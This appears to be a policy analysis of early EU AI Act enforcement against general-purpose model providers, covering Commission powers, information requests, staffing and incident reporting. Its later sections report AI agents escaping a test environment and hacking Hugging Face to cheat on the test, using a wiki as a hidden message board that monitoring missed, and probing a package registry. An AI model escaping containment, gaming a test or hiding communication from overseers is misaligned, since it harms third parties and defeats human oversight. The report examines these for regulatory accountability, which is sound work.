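Authorities already share methods, and this is worth continuing, but each one still has to test every model itself. The AI Office has too few staff to do that for the whole upper tier.

Mutual recognition would save the most work. Article 39 sets a precedent by allowing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to carry out third-party checks on high-risk systems, but the Act has no such provision for general-purpose models. A binding version would be premature, given how often the judges disagreed in the multilingual exercise. The AI Office can already use foreign results as evidence, provided it can explain and defend its own decision in court.

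The best time to catch problems through joint testing is before a model's release. Thurnherr and colleagues cite Britain's tests with the United States, Japan and Singapore as precedents, though their table of options lists joint evaluations only after release. The EU's arrangement with Singapore includes joint testing but does not specify when. The September dispute suggests that tests of American models would depend on the White House's approval. Starting with a European developer such as Mistral would be easier because Washington's approval would not be needed. If the company agreed, the AI Office could test its next large model with the French and British institutes.

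For American models, limited recognition looks more realistic. If a foreign institute finds a dangerous capability and can show the transcripts, the AI Office has good reason to investigate at once, and the scientific panel could use the evidence for a qualified alert. If the institute finds nothing, the Office should be more careful about relying on the result, because it may only mean the testers did not try hard enough.

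## The first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require providers to let it examine their models, whereas foreign institutes examine models by agreement. For a year before that date, providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not penalise them for ignoring these duties. During that year, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, mostly about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It still regards these dialogues as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

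The Commission cannot yet use these powers on every model, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3. It probably also covers nearly all of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above the compute threshold, since that list ends in mid-2025. For now, the Commission can enforce the upper-tier duties mainly on models released since August 2025.

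### The powers and their limits

| Power | Article | When the Commission can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | To check whether a provider complies | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks of an upper-tier model | None |
| Order the provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | Where necessary and appropriate | None |
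| Impose a fine | 101 | For a breach the provider committed intentionally or through negligence | None |

The AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer and can follow up with a decision that makes answering compulsory. The AI Act is stricter on paper, because refusing a request is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission seems to work in two stages under the AI Act too. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request that would come before any fine for not answering.

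If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would trace what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next version to answer them well.

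The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they had a contract with the model's developer, or any other developer, in the previous twelve months. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many probably earn their living from such contracts, so a strict approach would leave few candidates. The regulation lets the Commission appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, which makes recruitment easier.

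Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about it, so a news report about an incident is not enough. A structured dialogue usually comes first (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. If the Commission has made a preliminary finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

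Withdrawal would work well against a closed model, because its developer can cut off European customers within hours, but much less well against an open model that people have already downloaded.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million risks up to €15 million, or half its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Providers can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaching their main duties. They have at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a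 fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Some reports give 29 August, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had already told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post she wrote the following weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

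The Commission has not named the recipients. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI lists only 12 developers above the compute threshold, so most of the 30 or more recipients were probably in the lower tier.

The questions roughly followed the Act's two tiers. The larger group concerned copyright and training data, where the duties apply to every provider. Virkkunen said that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some of them may have believed they had until 2027, but the summary is one of the least demanding duties in the Act, and Euractiv had already found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none.

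Mätzler reports that providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions about Article 55. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by an AI. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

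Virkkunen said the Commission had left some providers off the list because it was already in close contact with them. A company's absence therefore does not mean that the AI Office was satisfied with it or had overlooked it, and the number of requests is a poor measure of how many providers comply.

### Complaints and staff

The AI Office also depends on other people to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels, all of them confidential:

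- a complaint tool, for anyone who suspects an infringement by the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises;
- a whistleblower tool, for people who work with providers of systems or general-purpose models;
- a channel for downstream providers who want to report the provider of the model they build on.

The last of these would suit the recruitment company if its developer had hidden a known bias. If the company's complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the company's views before closing the case without a fine. A novelist who thinks a developer ignored her opt-out from AI training has less recourse, because the public complaint tool covers systems and not models. She could perhaps use it if the developer also sells a chatbot.

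The Office has also found a lead scientific adviser, a post it was still trying to fill in March 2025. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, will support its work on testing and evaluating models. He also appears on the European Commission's list of the scientific panel's 60 members, on a page last updated in November. Holding both positions would be a little awkward, since one of the panel's tasks is to alert the Office to risks it may have missed.

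Staffing is a bigger problem. In June, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The safety unit and the evaluation unit may be the same.

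Thirty-six people amount to three for each developer that Epoch AI lists above the threshold, or about one for each model. That may be enough to read safety reports and ask good questions, but it is not enough to evaluate many models thoroughly. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a provider to reduce a risk.

The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even that many might do little more than keep pace with the number of models. If the Centre for the Governance of AI's projection for the end of 2028 is right, 160 people would mean 0.5 to 1.5 people per model above the compute threshold. This limited capacity is a practical reason to raise the threshold, however dangerous one thinks the models just above it are.

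### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The duty to report serious incidents had its first public test shortly before the Commission could enforce it. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

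Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because OpenAI could have informed the Commission privately without informing members of Parliament. The officials did not say how early they had heard. OpenAI could have told them after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July but before its own on 21 July. In that case, Hugging Face, the victim, would have disclosed the incident before OpenAI, which had the legal duty to report it.

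Two later cases raised more doubts. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it. The Next Web and Cornelißen report that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI did not report the case.

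The other case concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

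OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Euractiv suggests that the company reads the duty rather narrowly. There is a case for this, since agents do many odd things and a unit of 36 people could not study thousands of reports. But an attempted break-in deserves a report even if it fails, because other developers' supervisors can learn from the report what to look for. Reporting also carries less legal risk than companies may fear, since the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. A short form for near misses, as in aviation, would be a sensible addition.

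The Commission would also have trouble fining a company for its silence in May, because it had no power to fine anyone until August. It would have a better case if the company stayed silent after that.

### Models that escape before release

OpenAI has another possible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. According to The Next Web, the company said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) finds it unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test its developer meant to contain.

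*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, though the article is not the panel's opinion. The case for reporting is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, took part in the attack. An agent that ran entirely on an unreleased model would be harder to bring under Article 55.

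Parts of the Act suggest that its drafters wanted the upper-tier duties to begin before a model's release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends. But these duties fall only on providers, and a developer could say that it was not yet a provider because it had not decided to put the model it was testing on the market.

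The better reading is that an escaped model is no longer in a contained test, because the damage to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the developer intended the escape. A court might still hesitate to uphold a fine, since the developer did not choose to test the model in the real world. Legislators could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to tests that stay contained. Otherwise, the upper-tier duties may not apply to some of the most capable models when their developers know least about them.

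### From requests to cases

The Commission became firmer in September. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, where it also discussed how well people can monitor models' behavior and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions in the first requests included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

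Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the article, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech the same day that the Office had sent requests, but didn't name the companies. "Investigating" probably means gathering information here, since AFP describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

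By early December the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings, fined a provider or designated a model under Annex XIII, and no provider had publicly challenged its tier in court. The AI Office has sought advice on "embedded evaluations" of upper-tier models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The term suggests that evaluators would work inside the developers' companies, much as Hungary has proposed.

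The incidents support the idea of extra duties for the most capable models, because breaking out of a test and into another company's systems takes considerable skill. They are not evidence for or against the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be in the upper tier even if the Commission raised it tenfold.

A more informative case would be a developer just above the threshold contesting its classification, or a serious incident involving a strong model just below it. The Commission might never hear of such an incident, because lower-tier providers have no duty to report it. Most of the reports it receives will therefore concern the upper tier, even if models below the threshold cause just as many serious incidents.
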